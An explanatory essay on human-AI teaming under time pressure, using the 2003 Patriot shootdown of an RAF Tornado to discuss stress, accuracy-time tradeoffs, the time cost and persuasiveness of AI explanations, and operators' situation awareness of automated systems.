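# Human-AI teaming under time pressure and stress, and why explanations are not enough

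## Operators, autonomous systems and decisions under pressure

In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems depend on one another to reach a shared goal and adjust to each other as they work. Writers on military and aviation systems were already discussing machine teammates by the mid-1990s. By then, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had spent decades studying autopilots and control rooms. Much of their work concerns the operator, the person who supervises, directs or works beside an automated or autonomous system during a task. Pilots, emergency dispatchers, trauma doctors and air-defence crews are all operators. Often the system recommends an action, or is about to take one, and the operator has seconds or minutes to agree, refuse or do something else.

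On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming directly at them. They sent the electronic challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired.

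The symbol was wrong, for reasons the battery's crew could not see from the display. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in service worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its own crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and nobody had loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that might have drawn a reply. The British board of inquiry judged that if the battery's crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

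### The working vocabulary

An autonomous system can choose actions in situations its designers did not script, within limits that people set. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly distinguishes autonomy from automation by the ability to respond to situations that nobody explicitly programmed or anticipated. The Patriot of 2003 was closer to automation by that standard, since it matched tracks against fixed criteria. (The British inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", but it means apart from its headquarters.) The difference mattered little to the person at the console, because either way the crew had to decide whether to act on a machine's conclusion.

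An explanation is information about why a system reached an output or took an action, and it usually comes afterwards. Suppose the Patriot had explained at the time that the track was descending like an anti-radiation missile, heading for the battery and not answering the challenge. This would have been accurate, but it probably would not have changed the decision, because the same features had caused the misclassification. The crew did not know that a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would look exactly like this. That knowledge is part of a mental model, a person's lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails, which people have to build before the emergency. Display transparency differs from both explanations and mental models because it is a real-time view of the system's current actions, planned actions and level of confidence.

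Trust is an operator's attitude that a system will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain, a definition the National Academies take from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. Reliance is what the operator then does, which may be to follow the system, check it or override it. An operator who distrusts a system may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their exercises focused on generic threats, with little on spotting false alarms. Calibration is how well such trust matches the system's reliability in the case at hand. Directability is the operator's ability to quickly change what the system does during the task. In the Patriot case, this meant the option of holding fire.

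Cognitive teaming is the part of teaming in which operator and system share awareness, plans, attention and decisions. This includes situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. In the Patriot cabin, operator and system shared little more than a symbol.

The American inquiry found no negligence. Its board concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, and it attributed the misidentification to the transponder (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the routing of aircraft. Neither board's explanation relies on the crew having panicked. Still, a single accident cannot show what the right policy was. The crew could not know whether the track was a real missile.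 Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the track had been a missile, the delay could have killed them.

### Whether the word "team" fits

Some researchers think that calling AI a "teammate" or "collaborator" does harm. In an extract from *Human-Centered AI* published in the series *Hitting the Books*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that human teammates, partners and collaborators are very different from computers. He worries that designers who promise a perfect teammate will leave users misled and disappointed, and he prefers the term "tele-bots" for devices under human control. Sarkar (2023) argues that "collaboration" is misleading and gives the machine credit that belongs to the people whose labour went into it. He considers "tool" or "instrument" more accurate.

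In response to Shneiderman's objection, the National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate, but it defended the word on the grounds of interdependence. A soldier relies on a helmet or a map without having to coordinate with it, but a system that acts with some independence has to fit its actions to those of the people around it, and it needs more coordination as it becomes more capable. Military teams have also long included animals, so membership cannot depend on being human. In the committee's view, calling a person and a machine a team does not make them equal in authority or responsibility, and most of the literature it reviewed holds that the human should be in charge.

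This reply defends using the word among researchers and designers, but it does less to address Shneiderman's worry about what users hear. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested something close to that worry with 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Each manager reviewed documents containing planted errors, and the researchers varied only whether an "AI tool", an "AI employee" or a human employee had supposedly produced them. The label made no statistically significant difference across the whole sample. But about 23% of the managers worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, and the "employee" label lowered the share of errors this group caught by 7 percentage points, a relative drop of roughly 16% from the "tool" label. They also assigned more of the responsibility to the AI. The draft is preliminary,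 the effect appears in a subgroup, and the managers were reviewing office documents, not handling an emergency. The study therefore gives some reason for care with labels but little evidence about their effect in a cockpit.

The term "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experimental studies by how team members depended on one another, who led, how roles were divided and how members communicated. They found five main types, plus eight studies that matched no other study. In 18 of the 54 studies, the human only accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, which many people would call using a decision aid. Sixteen used teamwork games such as *Rocket League*, and seven concerned aviation, military or space settings. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one type apply to another, and this caveat applies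 to everything that follows. For example, a result from a cooperative video game may not hold for a dispatcher who confirms or rejects a suggested ambulance.

*Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays, reopened the debate about AI as a teammate. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose "sidekick" instead. For studying urgent decisions, the functional sense of "team" is enough. The operator and the system each do part of a job that neither completes alone, and the person remains answerable for the result.

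That answerability depends on meaningful control. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies report, held that such control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, enough understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. It also requires time to engage with the system and alter its behaviour. A shortage of time tends to weaken some of the other conditions too, because the operator needs time for the mental work of understanding and prediction.

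### What time pressure, workload and stress do to thinking

People use "time pressure", "workload" and "stress" almost interchangeably, but the terms refer to different things. An operator is under time pressure when they have less time than they would take to make the decision at their own pace. This depends on the task. A minute is ample for choosing a motorway exit but very short for identifying an unknown aircraft. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks use. Stress, as Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman describe it in *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), arises when a person judges that a situation may exceed their means of coping with it.

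Workload, stress and time pressure can occur separately. A dispatcher tracking six routine calls has a high workload, but perhaps no stress. A crew waiting through a quiet night for a missile attack may feel acute stress with nothing to do and no deadline. In an emergency, the three tend to occur together and intensify one another. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026), in *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, note that time pressure induces stress, which can begin before any deadline, when people expect to run short of time. Taking tasks away from an operator reduces workload but does not move the deadline, and extending the deadline may do little for someone who is frightened.

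The best-known account of stress and attention is J. A. Easterbrook's "The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior" (1959). It proposed that as emotional arousal rises, people use a narrower range of cues, losing those peripheral to the main task first. Moderate arousal can therefore improve performance if the peripheral cues are irrelevant, but if arousal keeps rising, the person begins to lose cues that the task needs, and performance falls. "Peripheral" here means peripheral to what the person is trying to do, wherever the information appears on the screen. For an operator intent on a threat, a panel that gives the system's reasons may well count as peripheral, although Easterbrook's hypothesis did not concern such panels.

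Stress also affects working memory, which lets a person hold and manipulate a few items for some seconds. In a meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on acute stress, Grant Shields, Matthew Sazma and Andrew Yonelinas (2016) found that stress on average impairs working memory and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Its effect on inhibition, the ability to hold back a response or ignore a distraction, depended on which kind of inhibition the task required. Workload also reduces the working memory available, because the operator's current tasks already occupy it. Under stress or a heavy workload, the operator therefore has less working memory available for an explanation, which must be held in mind alongside the recommendation and the situation to weigh them against each other.

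Neerincx and colleagues also describe how pressure affects the decision itself. Under time pressure, people rely on rules of thumb and the most salient cues, and integrate less information. Under stress, they consider fewer alternatives and commit more strongly to an initial choice. If that choice comes from a system's recommendation and is wrong, the operator is less likely to abandon it, and has the least capacity to find the error. The paper is an overview of earlier research, supplemented by two expert workshops, so it shows how specialists interpret the evidence but does not measure the size of the effects.

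Studies of experienced practitioners complicate the impression this list gives that people under pressure think badly. For "Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground" (1986), Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco asked fire commanders to take them through difficult incidents decision by decision. The commanders seldom described weighing one option against another. Klein called his model of what they did instead recognition-primed decision making. In this model, the commander recognises the situation as one of a familiar kind, and so knows which cues to watch, which goals are feasible, what to expect next and what course of action is typical. If time allows, the commander imagines carrying out that action, adjusts it if a problem appears, and moves to the next candidate only if it cannot be made to work, so the search ends at the first workable option.

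The process is quick because the commander does not compare options side by side. It also includes a check, because if events depart from what the familiar pattern led the commander to expect, the recognition was probably wrong. A decision aid can disturb both features. The Patriot display showed its crew a finished classification instead of the raw pattern, and crews who had practised little on false alarms had few expectations of what one would look like. The crew's recognition may then have worked smoothly from a false premise. This reading fits the British findings on training, though neither inquiry described the events this way.

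Chess is a cleaner test of how experts perform under time pressure than firefighting is, because analysts can grade every move. In a very small sample, Calderwood, Klein and Beth Crandall (1988) found that fast play reduced the quality of masters' moves only slightly, and that of weaker players' moves more. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) compared large numbers of grandmaster games by computer and found more and bigger errors in rapid games than in slow ones. Expertise therefore reduces the effect of time pressure but doesn't eliminate it, and even the best players benefit from extra time.

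That protection fairly clearly comes from practice with feedback. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long held opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) that intuition can be trusted under two conditions: the environment has regularities that a person can learn, and the person has had the practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders meet both conditions for ordinary building fires. An air-defence crew judging whether its own computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile has had almost no feedback on that judgement, however skilled it is otherwise. People in a human-AI team therefore also need to learn how the system fails, which experience of the task does not automatically teach them.

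### Trading accuracy for time

Deciding in haste makes errors more likely even when the decision maker is calm, and a simple model can be used to calculate by how much. Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in "A Theory of Memory Retrieval" (1978), to describe quick choices between two options. The decision maker takes in noisy evidence and keeps a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for the first option raises the total, and evidence for the second lowers it. The person chooses the first option if the total reaches an upper bound at +a, or the second if it reaches a lower bound at −a.

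Three quantities govern the result. The drift v is the average rate at which evidence moves the total towards the correct bound, so clear evidence means a high drift. The noise s is the size of the random fluctuation around that average. The bound a measures caution, the amount of evidence the person demands before acting. The model then gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

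where exp is the exponential function and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. Time pressure, on the usual account, lowers a. The table sets v = s = 1 and changes only the bound.

| Bound a | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.06 |

Halving the bound from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average time by more than two thirds, from 0.76 to 0.23 units, and lowers accuracy from 88% to 73%. Raising the bound brings diminishing returns. Going from 0.5 to 1 adds 15 percentage points of accuracy and about half a unit of time, while going from 1 to 2 adds only 10 more points and more than twice as much time. A person who acts early is therefore not necessarily reasoning badly, because if delay is harmful enough, deciding sooner with 73% accuracy is better than deciding later with 88%.

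The same arithmetic suggests how a partner could help. If the hurried bound stays at 0.5 but the drift doubles, so that each moment of looking yields twice as much useful evidence, accuracy returns to 88% and the mean time falls slightly further, to 0.19. A display that makes the decisive cue easier to see would increase the drift, while one that adds text to read might take up time without increasing it.

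A recommendation can also move the operator's starting point towards the bound for the recommended answer, and this could make wrong advice more damaging when the operator is hurried. Suppose a wrong recommendation shifts the start by 0.25 towards the wrong answer. With the cautious bound of 1, accuracy drops from 88% to 79%. With the hurried bound of 0.5, it drops from 73% to about 46%, worse than a coin toss, because the same shift now covers half the distance to the wrong answer. These figures illustrate the model and do not come from an experiment with operators.

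The model leaves out much of real emergency work. It has two options, while an operator can often also wait, ask a colleague or take a step that is easy to reverse. Its drift is constant, but the evidence changes as a situation develops. Decision makers then have to judge, as Neerincx and colleagues put it, whether waiting for more information will improve the outcome or merely delay the action. Unless the modeller adds them, the model omits fear, a second task and any difference in how serious the two errors are. Pressure may affect more than the bound. In "The Hare and the Tortoise", Babette Rae and colleagues (2014) found signs that people told to hurry also draw poorer evidence from the same material, which would lower the drift v as well as the bound a.

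The model's most important limitation in the Tornado case is its assumption that evidence, although noisy, points towards the truth on average. The Patriot crew's evidence pointed the wrong way. In the model's terms, the drift was negative, and with a negative drift a more cautious bound makes the wrong choice more likely, because more evidence of the same kind reinforces the mistake. More time to think in front of the same display might have achieved nothing. New evidence would probably have helped, either from the aircraft's changing flight path or from a link to someone who could see the rest of the sky.

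To use an explanation, an operator must take in the reasons, hold them in mind and test them against the situation. Pressure makes each of these steps harder, and when the system's inputs are misleading, its conclusion may be false even if its reasoning is sound. If the operator cannot take in reasons during the critical moment, what must the team supply instead, and how much of it must be in place beforehand?

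## What an explanation costs and when it can be used

An explanation takes time to read and more time to check, and how much time depends on its form. Suppose a system listens to an emergency call and advises the dispatcher to treat it as a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher is also talking to a frightened caller and wants an ambulance on its way within a minute. The system's designers could present its reasons in several ways, some better suited to that time limit than others.

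### Forms of explanation

One common kind of explanation shows how much each piece of input contributed to the system's output. Designers can colour the decisive words in the call transcript, rank the cues by weight in a bar chart, or list them in that order as text. For images, they often lay a heatmap over the areas that counted most. An explanation by example shows similar past cases, such as earlier calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the dispatcher might learn that the call would have had a lower priority if the caller had reported normal breathing.

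Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can explain their answers in prose. Some also produce a reasoning trace, a long intermediate text, before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary instead of the trace itself. A fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics consider such self-written explanations unreliable and unfaithful. Prose can also explain why a model is unsure, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations of this kind with explanations of why a model judges a claim true or false.

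### From the screen to the decision

An explanation in any of these forms can improve a decision only if the operator notices it, reads it, understands it, compares it with their own evidence and acts on the result. If any step fails, the operator is left with the bare recommendation, or with one that merely looks better supported.

Time pressure can disrupt each of these steps. Stress narrows attention, so a dispatcher focused on the caller may never look at the panel. Reading the explanation takes seconds, and the dispatcher is trying to listen at the same time. The reader can also misunderstand the explanation without knowing it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants could see either the model's reasoning trace or an argument that a second model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. They rated the argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of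 cases, and the trace in only 56.5%.

Operators can compare an explanation with their own evidence only if they have some. Acting on that comparison can take even longer, because accepting advice may take one key press, while rejecting it means working out what else to do. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, the average weight that 28 participants gave to the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

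### How long people take

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) observed that earlier work had compared forms of AI assistance on accuracy alone, leaving out time. Some of the most useful timings since then come from Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They were studying something else when they found that people spent very little time on the explanations.

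Participants, recruited online, predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of each student's grades, credits, family background and finances. The analysis covers 283 people, who made 15 predictions each. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. One group saw only the suggestion. The other groups also saw how much each item in the table had influenced it, shown as red and green highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as text.

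People took about 1.9 times as long to give their second answer with highlighting as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text. They took 54% as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

In a second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling the reader to choose the incorrect answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed to follow it. This is weak evidence about how people read explanations in general, because the instruction was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to look further. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the instruction too well and that it was a poor test of whether people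 were taking the task seriously.

The timings also need caution. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers chose their questions after seeing the data. The bar charts and text came from the second round, which used a differently built AI, so the format may not account for the whole difference. No participant was an expert in student support, and none faced a deadline.

Brief attention did not clearly make people less accurate. They were right 75.1% of the time when they gave their final answer within two seconds and 66.8% of the time when they took more than twenty, perhaps because easy cases take less time. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's own 73%. People can evidently get a lot from a suggestion without studying the reasons for it. But using a suggestion this way doesn't help them catch the AI's mistakes, which is what explanations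 are supposed to help with in an emergency.

### An illustration with a ten-second limit

The published model of these timings can roughly indicate which forms of explanation would fit a deadline. Its baseline is about 4 seconds, for someone who sees no explanation and whose first answer differs from the AI's. The times in the table are this baseline multiplied by the measured factors. The table also shows the estimated share of decisions that would finish within 10 seconds. These estimates use the model's spread between people, tasks and individual decisions, and assume that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Nobody has observed these calculated results under a real deadline.

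| Form of explanation | Typical time, AI disagrees | Share done within 10 s, AI disagrees | Typical time, AI agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 s | 87% | 2.2 s |
| Highlighting | 7.6 s | 63% | 4.1 s |
| Bar chart | 12.8 s | 38% | 6.9 s |
| Text | 16.0 s | 28% | 8.6 s |

Highlighting fits within the time limit in a typical case of disagreement, although more than a third of decisions would still overrun. The bar chart and the text do not fit. The multipliers are uncertain. Within their 95% confidence intervals, the bar chart could take as little as 8.2 seconds and highlighting as long as 10.3, but text would take at least 10.8 seconds and still overrun.

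All four forms of explanation fit in the time available when the AI agrees with the operator. Operators need explanations most when they disagree with the AI, but that is also when they spend the longest on them. Under a real time limit, people would probably skim or skip the explanation rather than miss the deadline, and the steps of understanding and comparison would suffer.

### Making explanations shorter

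The strongest reply is that designers can use short explanations. Wang and colleagues tested this with 44 people who watched 30-second first-person videos and imagined being the camera wearer. An AI assistant then suggested a digital action on a simulated smartwatch, which participants accepted or dismissed. The explanation was either free text or four short items with icons: the wearer's presumed goal, current activity, the object in use and the location.

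If the paper's coefficients are in seconds, free text added about 4.6 seconds to each decision compared with no explanation, while the four items added about 1.9, nearly 60% less. Participants also reported that the items took less mental effort to read. In another version, the explanation appeared automatically when the system's confidence was low, and otherwise participants had to press a button to see it. This version added about 2.7 seconds, so hiding the explanation saved no time compared with always showing the four items. Thirty participants complained about the extra effort.

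Participants accepted about 7 percentage points more suggestions when the short explanation was always on display than when there was no explanation. The study did not measure whether those suggestions were correct, and Wang and colleagues warn that the added trust may be superficial, based on simplicity instead of understanding. Twenty-three people found the icons, or the logic connecting them, hard to follow. Some of the time saved may have been time participants would otherwise have spent doubting the suggestion. Even short explanations take attention away from the task, and one participant said they would just dismiss the explanation while driving.

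The short format does help operators catch some errors. Someone standing in a garage who sees that the system has identified the room as a kitchen knows at once that it is wrong. This works only when the system has misread an input that the operator can check directly, which was not the Patriot crew's problem.

### Persuasive prose

In Spillner and colleagues' study, the bar charts and text made people considerably more likely to abandon their first answer for the AI's. Across all the groups, however, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 48% where it was right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, cites earlier experiments in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice and others in which they increased it.

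Language models make the question more pressing because they can produce a plausible defence of almost any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such explanations on 320 people. Each participant made 20 judgements, either about whether someone's income exceeded a threshold or about whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also saw a written explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each judgement, participants learned whether they had been right.

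The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect that was not statistically significant, and the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came from cases in which the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at following it more often when it was right, and explanations weakened that ability. This would explain how reliance could rise without a gain in accuracy.

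The extremely persuasive explanations also made responses slower and more variable. The recorded times understate how much time every written explanation took, because timing started only after the text had finished appearing word by word. Based on the average delay between words, a 100-word explanation would have taken about six seconds to appear, and an operator in an emergency would have to wait that long too.

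Lee and See's model of trust, which the National Academies committee applies to explanations, suggests why prose can persuade without informing. People may trust a source because it makes them feel safe, because it sounds like an expert, or because they have followed its reasoning. Following the reasoning is slow, so a pilot with ten seconds may have time to notice that a system talks like a pilot, but not to check whether its argument holds.

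Palod and colleagues also conclude that common forms of language-model explanation persuade people without informing them, but their figures are less clear-cut. They asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
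|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The reasoning trace raised acceptance of right answers without changing acceptance of wrong ones, which is an improvement. Arguments on both sides helped people most in spotting wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. Showing both sides is promising for decisions that can wait, but it gives people more to read. The researchers expected the session of eight problems to take about 20 minutes.

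### Explanations now or later

The National Academies committee judged that when time is short, explanations will mainly improve the mental models that operators bring to later situations, while decisions in the moment will rest mostly on display transparency, the real-time view of what the system is doing. It reasoned that taking in a long explanation requires spare mental capacity, so an operator with a heavy workload has to do it during a lull or after the event. A crew that learns in a debriefing how its system misclassifies aircraft can use that knowledge in the next engagement without having to read anything.

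The committee did not rule out that explanations can help with the decision at hand. They may help if the system recommends a course of action early enough for the operator to weigh its reasons. A dispatcher might have time to do this when planning ambulance cover for the next hour, but not when handling a suspected cardiac arrest.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) is the study hardest to reconcile with the committee's view. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021, 48 experienced workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. All of them saw a quality score from an AI, and a randomly assigned half also saw a heatmap highlighting possible faults. The heatmap raised average balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to sound and defective boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. Workers with the heatmap overruled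 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those with only the score. Both groups spent about five seconds on each image.

The heatmap worked because it made most of the steps between screen and decision very short. It marked a place on the picture the worker was already examining, and the worker could compare that place with an image of a faultless board to see whether a component was missing. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), argue that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A heatmap over a missing component makes the answer easy to verify, but a paragraph explaining why a student will probably drop out hardly helps anyone verify that prediction.

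In the same researchers' second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8% and again didn't slow them down; they took a little over ten seconds per image. But the gain came from following the AI more often when it was right. When it was wrong, radiologists with heatmaps overruled it less often, in 50.8% of cases compared with 57.7% for those without. Radiologists still have to judge whether a highlighted area is a lesion, and a heatmap over healthy tissue may make it look suspicious.

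Neither experiment was much like an emergency. The factory workers had about 10 seconds an image, or 35 minutes for the batch, and on average used only half that time. The main analysis also excluded six workers who ran out of time, although including them did not change the conclusions. Still, these results show that an explanation can help within seconds if people can check it at a glance.

Two experiments with simulated uninhabited-vehicle missions point to the same conclusion. They also blur the committee's distinction between displays and explanations, because the display showed operators some of the reasons for the advice during the task. In 2024, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reported an experiment in which participants chose vehicles for missions with advice that was right 75% of the time. Showing them how the aid had made its calculations improved their use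 of the advice, but showing its confidence did not. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found that a larger amount of supporting information led to faster decisions and lower reported workload than a moderate amount, but improved the decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

The committee's view therefore holds up well for explanations that operators have to read and interpret, but less well for those that direct them to evidence they can check at once. If explanations are saved for later, the mental model they build can go out of date. The committee expects people to struggle to keep accurate models of systems that learn or change through updates, so it wants more real-time information on the display. It also reports a 2021 argument by Christopher Miller, who doubts that operators in demanding military settings will have enough attention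 to spare for assessing the system, even with that information. He would have operators do that work during training, planning and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards. The committee left the disagreement open and called for research on what information to give when, for each kind of operation and amount of time available.

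## How operators keep track of what the system is doing

An operator who has no time to read an explanation still needs situation awareness, both of the system and of the world around it. Mica Endsley's "Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems" (1995), the standard account, divides situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection.

### Three levels of awareness

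Suppose an operator supervises three drones searching a flooded valley for stranded people, while an AI system plans their routes. One drone is 6 kilometres from base with 44% of its usable charge left. It uses 2% a minute and flies at 20 metres a second in still air, but a wind of 10 metres a second is pushing it away from base.

Perception means noticing the drone's charge, its distance from home and the wind. Comprehension means putting them together. Flying home against the wind, at half its normal speed, would take the drone ten minutes and use 20% of its charge, so for now it has power to spare. Projection means working out what comes next. Each further minute outward takes the drone 1.8 kilometres farther away and adds three minutes to the flight home, so it has to turn round within three minutes. An experienced operator would probably sense this without calculating it.

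The operator also needs to know that the planner is calculating the flight home from an hour-old forecast of calm air. Based on that forecast, the drone can keep going for almost seven minutes. An operator who understands the wind perfectly but does not know about the forecast may assume that the planner will turn the drone round in time.

According to the National Academies committee, awareness of an AI system includes knowing its status, assigned tasks, goals and progress, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the job and its next actions. This awareness differs from a mental model because much of it changes from minute to minute. An operator with a good mental model knows that the planner relies on forecasts, but needs situation awareness to know that today's forecast is out of date.

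Uncertainty can arise at every level. Endsley and Debra Jones, whose scheme the committee uses, distinguish uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen and whether the chosen action will work. A single confidence figure does not show which of these is the problem. In the drone search the data are stale, and the operator could fix that by entering the current wind.

### Measuring awareness by stopping the clock

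Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests operators' awareness rather than asking them to rate it, because someone who has missed a warning does not know that they missed it. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks factual questions. In the drone search, the experimenter might ask which drone has the least charge, whether it can still get home, and where it will be in three minutes. The experimenter then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation, and the task resumes.

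*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, identified 38 measurement tools and found more evidence of validity for SAGAT than for any other. People's ratings of their own awareness mostly did not match their scores on factual questions, perhaps because the ratings reflect confidence. The review also describes a meta-analysis of 152 studies, in which SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness 85.5% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. However, that meta-analysis was carried out by Endsley, who developed SAGAT, and the review found little good evidence on whether SAGAT scores are reliable.

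A freeze interrupts the work and may change the awareness it is supposed to measure. Of the 11 studies in Endsley's analysis that checked, none found that freezes harmed performance or raised workload, though other reviewers still consider the method intrusive. Nobody can freeze a real flight or resuscitation, so the technique is mainly suited to simulators.

Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory. An operator may sensibly check a battery reading when needed rather than memorise it, but will score worse for this when the display is blanked. Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, but that does not fully answer the objection, because someone with an excellent memory may also choose not to memorise a number that is always in view. An alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays on and times the answers. It detected expected differences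 in only 64% of studies, and the questions harmed performance or increased workload in six of the 15 studies that checked for these effects.

Critics also doubt the concept itself. Nadine Sarter and David Woods argued in the 1990s that "situation awareness" is a label for several different mental activities. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) examined a related concern, that the concept may not capture enough of the thinking behind good performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Awareness therefore seems useful, but a display that improves it may not improve performance.

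### Out of the loop

People who supervise automation tend to be slower to detect a problem and then to understand it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it can affect even diligent operators.

At first the drone operator plans the routes by hand and has to watch the wind and the batteries to do it. When the planner takes over, the operator no longer needs to watch them for that purpose. The planner works well for weeks, so the operator reasonably spends the time studying video of the flood. The operator still glances at the wind reading but thinks less about what it means, because they no longer use it to make decisions. Automation can also remove cues. A pilot flying by hand may feel through the controls that the aircraft is getting harder to keep level, while an autopilot can compensate for the same change until the autopilot reaches its limit.

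When something goes wrong, the operator has to notice it, work out what the automation was doing and why, and only then choose a response. The three minutes may run out during the second step. The crew of Air France flight 447 had to work out what was happening after their autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account in "The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation" (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, until it failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Situation awareness fell less when participants kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought it most likely fell because participants had shifted from actively working with information to passively receiving it.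 If they were right, showing operators more information can solve only part of the problem, because operators also need a reason to use it.

Lack of practice adds to the difficulty. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including emergencies. Operators then face the hardest cases with skills they seldom use.

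Endsley calls the resulting dilemma the automation conundrum. In the wording the National Academies committee adopts, the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and be able to take over. An operator who sees 100 decisions a shift gets about five reminders to stay alert per shift if the system fails once in 20 decisions, but only about one every 20 shifts if it fails once in 2,000.

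The more reliable system can still be the better choice despite the conundrum. Suppose operators catch 80% of the less reliable system's frequent failures but only 20% of the more reliable system's rare ones. The less reliable system still produces an uncaught failure every shift, while the more reliable one produces one every 25 shifts. But the rare failures may also be the strangest and most serious, and a plan that relies on operators to catch them would miss four in five.

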